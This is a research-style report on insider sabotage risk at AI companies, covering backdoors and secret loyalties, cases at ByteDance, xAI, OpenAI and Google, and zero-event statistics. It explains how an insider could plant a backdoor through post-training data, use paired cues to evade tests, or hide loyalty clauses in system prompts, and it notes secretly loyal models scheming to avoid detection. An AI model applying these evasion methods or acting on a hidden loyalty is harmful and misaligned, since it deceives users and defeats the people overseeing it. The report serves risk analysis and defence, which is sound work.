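# What the absence of observed insider sabotage tells us about AI lab security

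## The question, the people with access and the terms used

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give many of their staff the means to change those models. Researchers choose the data a model learns from, engineers write the code that trains it, and operations staff run the computers that hold the trained model. Anyone in these jobs could misuse their access to damage a model or to plant behaviour in it without the company's knowledge. Security specialists call the general problem insider risk, meaning the danger from people an organisation has trusted with access.

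Very few of the known cases of insider misconduct at AI companies involved tampering. Thousands of people could have tampered with leading models and no serious case has come to light, so the risk may seem low.

This argument has some merit. If insiders tampered often, and tampering usually came out, the public would have heard of many cases by now. But the argument depends on how much opportunity insiders have had and how likely tampering is to come out, and nobody outside the companies knows either well.

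### Insiders and sabotage

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an AI company's systems, such as an employee, a contractor or an intern. Some security writers use the word more narrowly. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, reserves it for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's national authority for personnel security long used a similar definition, under which an insider was someone who exploited legitimate access or intended to. In 2023 it changed the definition to include anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. This report counts honest people as insiders because it would otherwise make no sense to ask what fraction of insiders betray trust.

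An engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited is an insider in this sense, but a hacker who logs in with that engineer's stolen password is not. AI systems are also excluded, although Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that a model with privileged access poses much the same danger as a person with it. The record in question is of human behaviour, and including software agents would muddle it.

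Sabotage means deliberate, unauthorised tampering with a model, its data, its code or its infrastructure. Theft and spying are separate acts. An employee who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) seriously harms the company but does not change how the model behaves.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two kinds of attack. "Model sabotage" aims to make a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. "Model subversion" aims for a model that works well but serves somebody else. Here, "sabotage" covers both, as well as bugs that someone plants in the training infrastructure to slow a company down. Banerjee and Aarne consider such bugs quite plausible but leave them outside their scope.

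The distinction matters because the two kinds of damage are not equally visible. Companies constantly measure their models' performance, so a model that has become noticeably worse should attract attention, even if nobody suspects that a person caused it. Subversion covers a wider range, with a general political slant at the crude end. Evaluators can find such a slant by asking the model enough political questions.

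A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen cue appears, which makes it harder to find. The cue might be an odd phrase, a random string of letters, or a circumstance, such as signs that the model is working on US government software. To avoid detection in the company's own tests, an attacker can make the backdoor depend on two cues together, one of which is unlikely to appear in a test.

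A secret loyalty is a model's concealed, trained-in tendency to serve a particular person or group, with or without a cue. In the simplest form, a model might slant its answers whenever a certain government comes up. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that schemes for its master across many kinds of situations and adapts to avoid being caught. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to do this but might acquire them in the near future. They note that such a loyalty could be planted in the same way as a backdoor, and that the difference would be in how capable the model is. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* adds that AI systems could pass secret loyalties on to their successors. A single act by an insider could then keep having effects long after that person had left the company.

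The absence of observed sabotage is decent evidence that insiders have not done crude damage, which tends to be noticed, but much weaker evidence that they have not planted backdoors or secret loyalties, which are designed to go undetected.

### Who can tamper with a model

In pre-training, a large language model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples and ratings shape how the model behaves. The company then stores the weights, loads them onto servers and usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. Sabotage can happen at any of these stages, and different people control different stages.

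Pre-training data is the exception, because an attacker can tamper with it without working for the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny was an outsider, so the episode is not evidence about the honesty of insiders, but it shows that investigators who find poisoned pre-training data cannot assume an employee put it there. Outsiders, however, cannot be sure that their text will survive the company's filters or have the intended effect if it does.

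Post-training suits an insider better. The data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it (users' ratings of a chatbot's answers are an exception). An insider can also read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than data collected from the internet, because they expect attacks from outsiders and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists several ways to attack this stage, including interfering with the human feedback or with the written principles that guide the training.

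Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If that holds for larger models, a person who can add a small batch of data may have relevant access, even if they don't run the whole dataset.

Editing the weights directly is easier to detect. Setting some of them to zero leaves zeros that are easy to see, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above that of the copies developers save throughout training. Replacing the entire file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere is a more serious threat. As a defence, Banerjee and Aarne favour computing a digital fingerprint of the weights at each stage and checking that it still matches.

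The system prompt takes the least skill to change, but a colleague would easily spot a plainly worded instruction to favour somebody. Banerjee considers such an instruction implausible and thinks a loyalty clause hidden inside innocent-looking text is more plausible.

Junior and senior staff have different advantages as potential saboteurs. Junior researchers handle the data and training runs directly, and their daily work attracts little notice. Executives seldom touch the code, but they can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the reviews that might expose them. The word "unauthorised" is also harder to apply to executives, who may have the formal power to approve the change in question. A change that an executive orders and conceals from the board still counts as sabotage, because the executive's authority comes from the company.

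### Counting the people with access

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for sabotage observed, counted in person-years of relevant access. One person with access for three years contributes three person-years, and so do three people with access for one year each. Access is relevant only if the person could have altered a model. A year worked by a recruiter or lawyer who could not have done so provides no evidence about what people do when they can. Counting all staff therefore inflates the exposure and makes the same clean record look more impressive than it is.

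Still, the headcounts that companies publish are company-wide. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to register for a public share sale. Based on the company's registration papers, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a headcount of about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) puts staff costs at $106,920 per employee a month, which implies the same headcount. The filed figures for OpenAI are much more limited. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) cites the British arm's accounts, which show an average of 110 staff in 2025, but little can be inferred from this about the company as a whole.

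The growth behind these numbers matters as much as their size, because it means most of the seemingly reassuring experience is less than two years old. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Interpolating between Anthropic's known headcounts gives between 5,000 and 6,500 staff-years from the start of 2023 to September 2026, depending on whether hiring was steady or sped up. More than four-fifths of that total falls after the end of 2024.

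We can only guess how many of these people could tamper with a model. Dave Banerjee's rough estimate is 500 to 2,000 across the leading companies. He was estimating how many people a model might secretly be loyal to, in order to argue that auditors could test for loyalty to each of them. The estimate is still relevant here because most of those people were technical insiders with access to training infrastructure. It is far below the total staff of even one large company. If one in five Anthropic employees had relevant access (a share invented for illustration), the company's 5,000 to 6,500 staff-years would include only 1,000 to 1,300 person-years of exposure.

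The count can also be too low if it leaves out people who are not on the payroll. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The amendment excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the policy's ASL-3 security standard has to withstand. The policy applies that phrase to people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Participants in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online argument about the policy, disagreed over whether this includes staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres hold the weights. One thought it "a big stretch" to include them. The other side replied that a data-centre executive can more or less walk up to the machines.

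People with physical access to the machines surely count as insiders for theft, but the case for counting them is weaker for sabotage. Someone who can reach a server may be able to copy a file from it, but changing what a model has learned without being noticed usually takes access to the training process or at least a way to swap the file. The case is stronger for contractors who write or rate post-training examples, and they may not appear in a company's headcount.

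### An illustration, and what "no known sabotage" means

Because the real exposure is so uncertain, an invented case makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that 1,000 people have each had relevant access for five years, giving 5,000 person-years of exposure, and that none of them is known to have committed sabotage. The figure of 1,000 is within Banerjee's range, but the steady five years are a simplification because most staff arrived recently. If 5,000 people had each had access for one year, the total would be the same, but any hidden sabotage would have had much less time to emerge.

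The sabotage rate is the expected number of acts of sabotage per person-year of access. At a rate of one act per 1,000 person-years, the illustrative group would have produced five acts on average. Probability theory can also be used to infer which rates remain plausible from the number of acts seen, but only after "seen" is defined.

"No known sabotage" could mean that nobody committed any, that someone did and nobody inside the company noticed, or that the company noticed and did not tell the public. Someone who relies on news reports cannot tell which is true. A company's security team can rule out the third possibility but not the second. Even the team may find damage without realizing it was deliberate, because a planted bug can look exactly like an accidental one, and the engineers who fix it may never ask which it was.

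The detection probability, d, is the chance that a given observer knows by now about an act that took place. It depends on the observer as well as the act. Suppose the security team in the illustration recognises half of all sabotage, and one in five of the acts it recognises becomes public. If acts become public in no other way, d is 0.5 for the team and 0.1 for the public. If the group had committed five acts, the team would know of two or three on average, while the public would know of 0.5 on average and quite often of none.

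## Known cases of insider misconduct at AI companies

Courts, reporters and the companies have described at least five cases of insider misconduct at AI companies. Three involved tampering with a model or its training, and the other two involved theft and alleged spying. No insider in these cases is known to have planted a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a model. The cases are almost the only direct evidence of how misconduct at an AI company comes to light.

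### Disrupted training runs at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. Tian was a student at Peking University and had worked in ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. In a November notice to all staff, ByteDance said the intern had written and altered code to attack the team's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (Marketing-Interactive, *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*).

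The public learned of the incident in October 2024 through rumours on Chinese social media, which mentioned 8,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance did not confirm the dismissal until these rumours spread, about two months after the event. It called the figures "seriously exaggerated" and said the intern's actions had not affected its large models, online business or commercial projects, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. No duty to disclose seems to have prompted the confirmation.

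A Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian in late November 2024. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual to sue an intern and to seek such a large sum. Company insiders told the Chinese press that the company had first left the matter to Tian's university and sued because he kept denying everything and blaming another intern.

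The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tian says the sum equals his three years of intern pay plus the company's legal costs, while some reports treat the loss of his pay as an additional penalty. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

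That month Tian gave a new account on a podcast, which 杨 (2026) summarised in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. Tian now admits he used a chatbot to write a program that stopped or stalled another intern's jobs. He says he ran it by hand about five times over roughly ten days, because the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and the team's leaders had done nothing about it. He accepts the award but rejects the word "poisoning".

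Former colleagues published a long rebuttal within 13 hours, and five of them signed it by name, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. They say the tampering ran from March to July 2024 and affected two projects. The first was a small image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs. From April the target was Goku, a video model that was using more and more of the team's computing power while Tian ran a large project of his own.

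According to the colleagues, Tian altered software shared by the whole training cluster so that runs failed intermittently in ways that looked like hardware faults or chance numerical errors. Goku's training at first failed every day or two, and later could not run for even two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the fault. The colleagues say Tian attended the debugging meetings and adjusted his code in response to whatever they were checking. Some of them began to doubt their own technical judgment.

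Tian was caught by luck when a team member happened to notice altered code on one machine on July 30. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in. The next day, another colleague found a batch of scripts in Tian's personal folder.

This account comes entirely from people whose work Tian damaged and who wanted to warn his investors. 凤凰网 looked into three of the signatories and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku project, so they were in a position to know what happened, though that does not prove them right. Tian's own account is also weak evidence, because he spent 2024 saying someone else had done it, and ByteDance's dates contradict his figure of ten days. An award for breach of contract does not establish how long the tampering lasted, but several weeks seems a reasonable minimum.

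A saboteur may therefore have worked for up to two months before anyone recognised the sabotage, going by the company's dates, or for nearly five months, going by the colleagues' dates. This was about as conspicuous as sabotage gets. The team knew from dozens of failed runs that something was wrong, but they still looked for a bug.

According to the colleagues' account, the developers of the image generator could not get it to train properly in March when they used a component that Tian had supplied. The problem went away when one of them downloaded a fresh copy. Nobody suspected a person, and they recognised the episode as sabotage only after the discovery in July. Without that discovery, they would have gone on thinking it was an ordinary bug.

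The colleagues also allege that Tian put up a model for the team to test every day and presented it as his own project's work, when it was a freely available model from elsewhere. They say a hidden word in every request kept its output from matching the original's too closely. Testers wondered why city skylines kept appearing in the backgrounds of their pictures, but worked out the reason only after he had left. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations by mid-October 2026.

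Tian's career continued after he was caught. By October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million, and he said the attention had helped the business. The prospect of getting caught may deter other insiders less than companies hope.

### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI has twice said that an employee altered its system prompt without permission.

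In February 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to suppress criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The chatbot had been naming both men as leading sources of misinformation, and people noticed when its answers softened. xAI admitted the change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the person "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked anyone for confirmation.

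The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever users asked, including in replies to questions about baseball and a photo of a dog. Users noticed the same day, and a New York Times reporter began documenting the replies, which had stopped by Thursday. Late Thursday evening, nearly two days after the change, xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that somebody had "circumvented" its code review, as Newsday (2025) reported.

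xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It could have done most of this in February, after an employee rewrote the prompt without asking, but three months later another such rewrite got through.

It remains unclear who made the May change and whether it was really unauthorised. xAI did not name the employee. Both changes suited Musk, the company's owner, since the first protected him from criticism and the second echoed views he often posts. The Decoder doubted xAI's account partly for this reason. If someone with the authority to change Grok had openly ordered either edit, it would not be sabotage as defined here. The only evidence that the edits were unauthorised is xAI's word, and xAI had an obvious motive to blame an employee. Still, it admitted that its review process had failed, which was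 itself embarrassing. This report counts both edits as tampering below, though that doubt remains.

Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried the chatbot while it was malfunctioning. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often." If she is right, whoever wrote the instruction meant it to be less noticeable. Had the answer appeared only when users asked about South Africa, it would have looked like ordinary bias and might have lasted for weeks.

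Publishing Grok's prompt lets outsiders see changes to the prompt, but not changes made to the model in other ways. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its old criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might also be steering Grok by other means, such as further training. Nobody has shown that an insider did this.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI and stolen documents at Google

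In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with eavesdropping, which is spying rather than sabotage. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about September 28. Staff found it on September 30, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

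OpenAI then had to work out whose device it was. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use it. The company added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag unattended in another room. It held a similar recorder, his wallet and his identification. OpenAI says its own AI models helped it understand the device and trace it to him.

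The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and a court unsealed the complaint on October 13, about two weeks after the discovery. He pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan, who replied that he would not leave until his shares vested (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). The defence later said prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets and none that he acted as a Saudi agent. A judge released him on $1 million bail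 on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors reply that the defence has no grounds to treat their investigation as finished (凤凰网, *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026). The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). This is probably true, but it rules out only what the company's monitoring would have detected, and the wider record has the same limitation.

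Google engineer Linwei Ding took hundreds of confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a start-up in China. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Of the five cases, only this one has led to a criminal conviction.

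Neither Ding's conviction nor the charge against Alfozan involves sabotage, but each is evidence that AI companies employ some people who would betray them. An insider who copies files for a rival has a different goal from one who plants a backdoor, and usually needs the model to keep working. But some motives, such as money, a grievance or loyalty to another country, could lead to either act.

### Counting the cases

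Whether there are known cases of sabotage depends on what counts as sabotage. In the table below, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and tampering is covert if its effects are meant to go unnoticed or be mistaken for something innocent.

| Definition | Known cases | Which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any insider misconduct, including charges not yet tried | 5 | ByteDance, xAI (February and May 2025), OpenAI, Google |
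| Any tampering | 3 | ByteDance, xAI (both) |
| Tampering with a released frontier model | 2 | xAI (both) |
| Tampering with training | 1 | ByteDance |
| Covert tampering with a released frontier model | 0 | None |

Only the last row has a count of zero, and only because it includes both conditions. Removing "covert" would add the two changes to Grok, and removing "released frontier model" would add the ByteDance case, at least if the colleagues are right that Tian disguised his tampering as random faults.

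Even the zero in the last row may leave out an attempt. If Golbeck is right about the botched instruction, someone at xAI may have tried to tamper covertly with a released model and failed to keep it hidden. The row counts only covert acts that worked for a while and then became public. Acts that are still hidden can't appear in the table, so a low number in that row would be unsurprising whether covert acts were rare or common.

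All the counts are minimums because they include only cases that a company, a court or a reporter has made public. A thorough search of civil lawsuits over trade secrets would probably raise the count in the first row.

The incidents and the person-years must also come from the same set of companies. Someone estimating the sabotage rate at only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can leave out ByteDance and xAI and report no known tampering, as long as they count person-years at those three companies alone and did not choose the companies based on where incidents happened. If they count staff across the whole industry, they cannot drop ByteDance on the grounds that it is Chinese, or xAI on the grounds that it is careless. A single incident raises the usual upper bound on the rate by more than half compared with none.

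Sabotage can also be counted by case or by act. The sabotage rate in this report is a number of acts, and even Tian admits to about five. Because one person with one grievance committed all five, they are weaker evidence about other insiders than five acts by five people would be. It seems better to count the affair as a single case when judging how many insiders turn to sabotage, and to count the acts when judging how much damage one of them can do.

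### What gave the insiders away

In each tampering case, people noticed the effects before anyone knew the cause. Training runs crashed at ByteDance, and Grok's answers changed publicly. The OpenAI case had no visible effects, but there was a physical object to find behind a television.

The suspects also seem to have been careless. Their accusers say Tian kept his scripts in a folder under his own name and Alfozan left his wallet in a bag with a recorder. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May made it talk about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. Careless insiders are easier to catch, so they would make up most of the known cases even if most insiders who turn against AI companies were careful.

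The login records exposed Tian only because he had no obvious reason to be on that machine. If the machine's owner had altered the code, the same records would have looked normal. Alfozan likewise stood out on camera because he had no authority to use the room. Such evidence is useful for catching people who stray outside their jobs, but it is poorly suited to catching those who misuse the access their jobs require.

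The poisoning of DeepSeek's training data became known because the outsider who did it, known as Pliny the Liberator, announced it. The stunt would have been pointless if nobody had heard of it. Without the announcement, anyone who found the gap in the model's guardrails would probably have taken it for an ordinary flaw, since users find ways around the guardrails of most models. An employee who had planted the same text would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

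It is easy to imagine a case with none of these giveaways. Suppose an engineer who prepares post-training data adds a few hundred examples that teach a backdoor. The training run finishes on time, and the model scores as well as expected. The access logs show the engineer opening only the usual files. The published system prompt stays the same, and users notice nothing because none of them happens to type the trigger. The company would find the backdoor only if a reviewer read those particular examples closely, a colleague talked, or auditors looked for hidden behaviour in a model that seemed to be working well.

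## What zero incidents would show if every incident were seen

A count of known cases can miss an engineer who plants a well-hidden backdoor. But a clean record would be limited evidence even if nobody could hide anything. To see why, suppose the detection probability is 1, so everyone learns of every act of sabotage as soon as it happens. In the illustration of 1,000 people with access for five years, "no known sabotage" would then mean that nobody committed any.

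The sabotage rate could still be above zero, because a group with a low rate can easily go years without an act of sabotage. At one act per 10,000 person-years, a group with 5,000 person-years of exposure would average half an act, and about 61% of such groups would have a clean record. At ten acts per 10,000 person-years, the average would be five, and fewer than 1% of groups would have a clean record. The illustrative record is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but hardly any against the lower one.

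### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem with a treatment that has not harmed anyone yet. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) offers them a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, a doctor can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the reasoning to surgeons. If every patient runs a risk p, one patient escapes the complication with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the risk at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

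(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* derives the 3 from a logarithm. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This shortcut slightly overestimates p for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%. With 5,000 patients the difference is negligible.

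Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a vascular injury. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for removing an appendix, and Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rested on a single study.

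The 95% confidence level means that if the true risk were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the risk is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each level of risk was beforehand.

### From patients to person-years

A patient either has a complication or does not, but an engineer can tamper with a model several times in a year. The Poisson distribution suits repeated acts better because it describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a steady rate. If the sabotage rate is λ per person-year and the exposure is T person-years, the expected number of acts is λT and the chance of none is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of 2.996/T, which the rule of three rounds to 3/T.

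The choice of time unit doesn't affect the yearly bound. The illustrative 5,000 person-years equal 60,000 person-months, which gives a bound of 3/60,000 per person-month. Multiplying by twelve gives the same yearly figure as before.

In the illustration, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.0006 acts per person-year. If the same 1,000 people keep their access for another year, that rate would produce 0.6 acts on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. So even if every incident were seen, five years without sabotage would not rule out a nearly even chance of it in the sixth.

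The number of people does not affect that 45%. With 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the bound on the rate per person would be ten times lower, but ten times as many people could commit sabotage. For a stable group, the figure depends only on the length of the clean record relative to the period ahead.

Zero incidents is weaker evidence of safety at companies that have grown quickly. If one in five Anthropic employees has relevant access (the share invented earlier), the company has accumulated only 1,000 to 1,300 person-years of exposure since the start of 2023. Its staff at the end of September 2026 would add about 1,060 more in a single year. Even if no employee with access had ever tampered with anything, the upper bound on the expected number of acts in that year would be between 2.4 and 3.2. As Eypasch and colleagues say of small surgical series, a high upper bound reflects a lack of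 data rather than a high risk, so this one does not mean Anthropic is more dangerous than a company with a steady workforce.

### How much a single incident would change

The same method works when the count is not zero. For one act, the bound is the expected number of acts at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one or none. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists these bounds, which replace the 3 in the rule of three. The table applies them to the illustrative 5,000 person-years.

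| Acts seen | Numerator | Upper bound per 10,000 person-years | Chance of an act next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 45% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 9.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 12.6 | 72% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 15.5 | 79% |

A first act would raise the upper bound by 58%. It would change the lower bound more, because it would rule out the lowest rates, which a clean record cannot do. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event*, which uses a slightly different method, puts the 95% range after one event in N observations at about 0.1/N to 4.7/N, or 0.2 to 9.4 acts per 10,000 person-years in the illustration.

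Between zero and three of the known cases at AI companies count as tampering, depending on the definition. The choice of definition can raise the numerator from 3.00 to 7.75, a factor of 2.6. Banerjee's estimate of the number of people with access, 500 to 2,000, is uncertain by a factor of four. Better figures on access would therefore narrow the estimated rate at least as much as agreeing on whether the changes to Grok were sabotage.

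The numerator also depends on the confidence level. For a clean record it is 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%, which is almost as high as the 95% figure for one act. Some analysts use 3.69, which comes from a two-sided 95% interval. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, point out that this is really a 97.5% interval, because its lower end cannot go below zero and so all the chance of error is at the top.

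All these figures assume that the analyst chose the period and the companies before looking at the results. A reader of Cook's explanation asked whether, in a book with an error on the first page and none on the next 300, the clean pages could count as a sample of their own. They could not, at least if the error is the reason for starting on page two. Starting xAI's record in June 2025, just after the second change to Grok's prompt, would have the same problem. That starting date would be easier to defend if xAI's new review rules had changed what an employee could do, but that would need separate evidence.

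### Why a bound is not a best estimate

The upper bound helps show whether a clean record is long enough to be reassuring, but it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. If the rate in the illustration were 6 per 10,000 person-years, the group would have had a one in twenty chance of going five years without sabotage. At 1.4 per 10,000, the chance would have been even.

Dividing acts by exposure gives a rate of exactly zero, and a company that used zero in its risk calculations would never spend anything on preventing sabotage. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, recommend 2/(5n) as an estimate for a clean record of n trials. It approximates a method that minimizes the largest expected error. For the illustration, it gives 0.8 acts per 10,000 person-years, less than a seventh of the upper bound.

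Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital where two complications occurred in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a risk of 0.4%. The hospital then had a radiologist check every tube, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure. Anyone who compared that with the old 0.4% would think the check had made the procedure six times as risky. Quigley and colleagues estimate the new risk at 0.32% and conclude that the check reduced it. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because at the old risk there was already about a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. But they are right that an upper bound should not be compared with a measured rate as though both were estimates, and the same applies to comparing an AI company's upper bound with another industry's measured rate.

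Bounds also become misleading when people multiply them. An analyst might estimate the harm from sabotage by multiplying the sabotage rate by the chance that a tampered model reaches the public and by the chance that it then does serious damage. If each figure is a 95% upper bound, the product describes a case in which all three are near their worst at once. Quigley and colleagues warn that the result is more pessimistic than the 5% error rate suggests.

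### Choosing a prior when the count is zero

Bayesian statistics gives a distribution of plausible rates, from which an analyst can take a best estimate or a bound. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before they saw the record, and uses the record to update it to this distribution, called the posterior. Choosing the prior is the difficult part.

The oldest choice of prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Agresti, in a seminar, traces it to Bayes in 1763 and Laplace in 1774. It leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event as (y + 1)/(n + 2) after y events in n trials. If each person-year in the illustration counts as a trial, the estimate is 1/5,002, or about 2 acts per 10,000 person-years. Under this prior, the rule of three can also be read the way most people read it, as a 95% chance that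 the rate is below about 3/n.

The uniform prior can also give a forecast. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise treating 3 as a limit on the number of events in a second sample of the same size, because 3 limits the average and the actual number can be higher by chance. In the illustration, the uniform prior gives about a 6% chance of more than three acts over the next five years. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of future events.

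Breitung and Maes also favour the uniform prior. They were prompted by a Canadian broadcast in which somebody called a set of pipeline joints absolutely safe because none had ever failed. A common fix is to pretend that the next joint will fail, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 1) after n joints without a failure. They object that this is almost the same as 1/n, the estimate if one of the n joints had really failed. Using Laplace's rule both before and after a failure avoids this problem, because one failure doubles the estimate from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2), even though 1/(n + 2) is also close to 1/n.

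The statistician R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors because the results depend on the scale. A prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over their logarithms, and the data don't determine which scale to use. Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that avoids this problem and puts more weight near 0 and 1. After no incidents, it gives an estimate of about 0.5/n, half of Laplace's. In the illustration, the estimate is 1 act per 10,000 person-years, with a 95% upper limit of 3.8 instead of 6.0.

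With no acts on record, the choice between these priors changes the estimate by a factor of two, whereas with 100 it would change it by about half a percent. Specialists have not settled which prior to use. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior, while Semkow (2023), who studied zero counts in physics, preferred the most informative of the priors he compared.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that none of the standard priors is neutral when the count is zero, and that analysts should use what they know. This seems right for sabotage, because a uniform prior on the yearly chance that an insider commits sabotage conflicts with what employers believe. It implies a 50% probability that most insiders commit sabotage every year, and only a 0.1% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000.

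Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a medical scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior based on the old agent, with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%.

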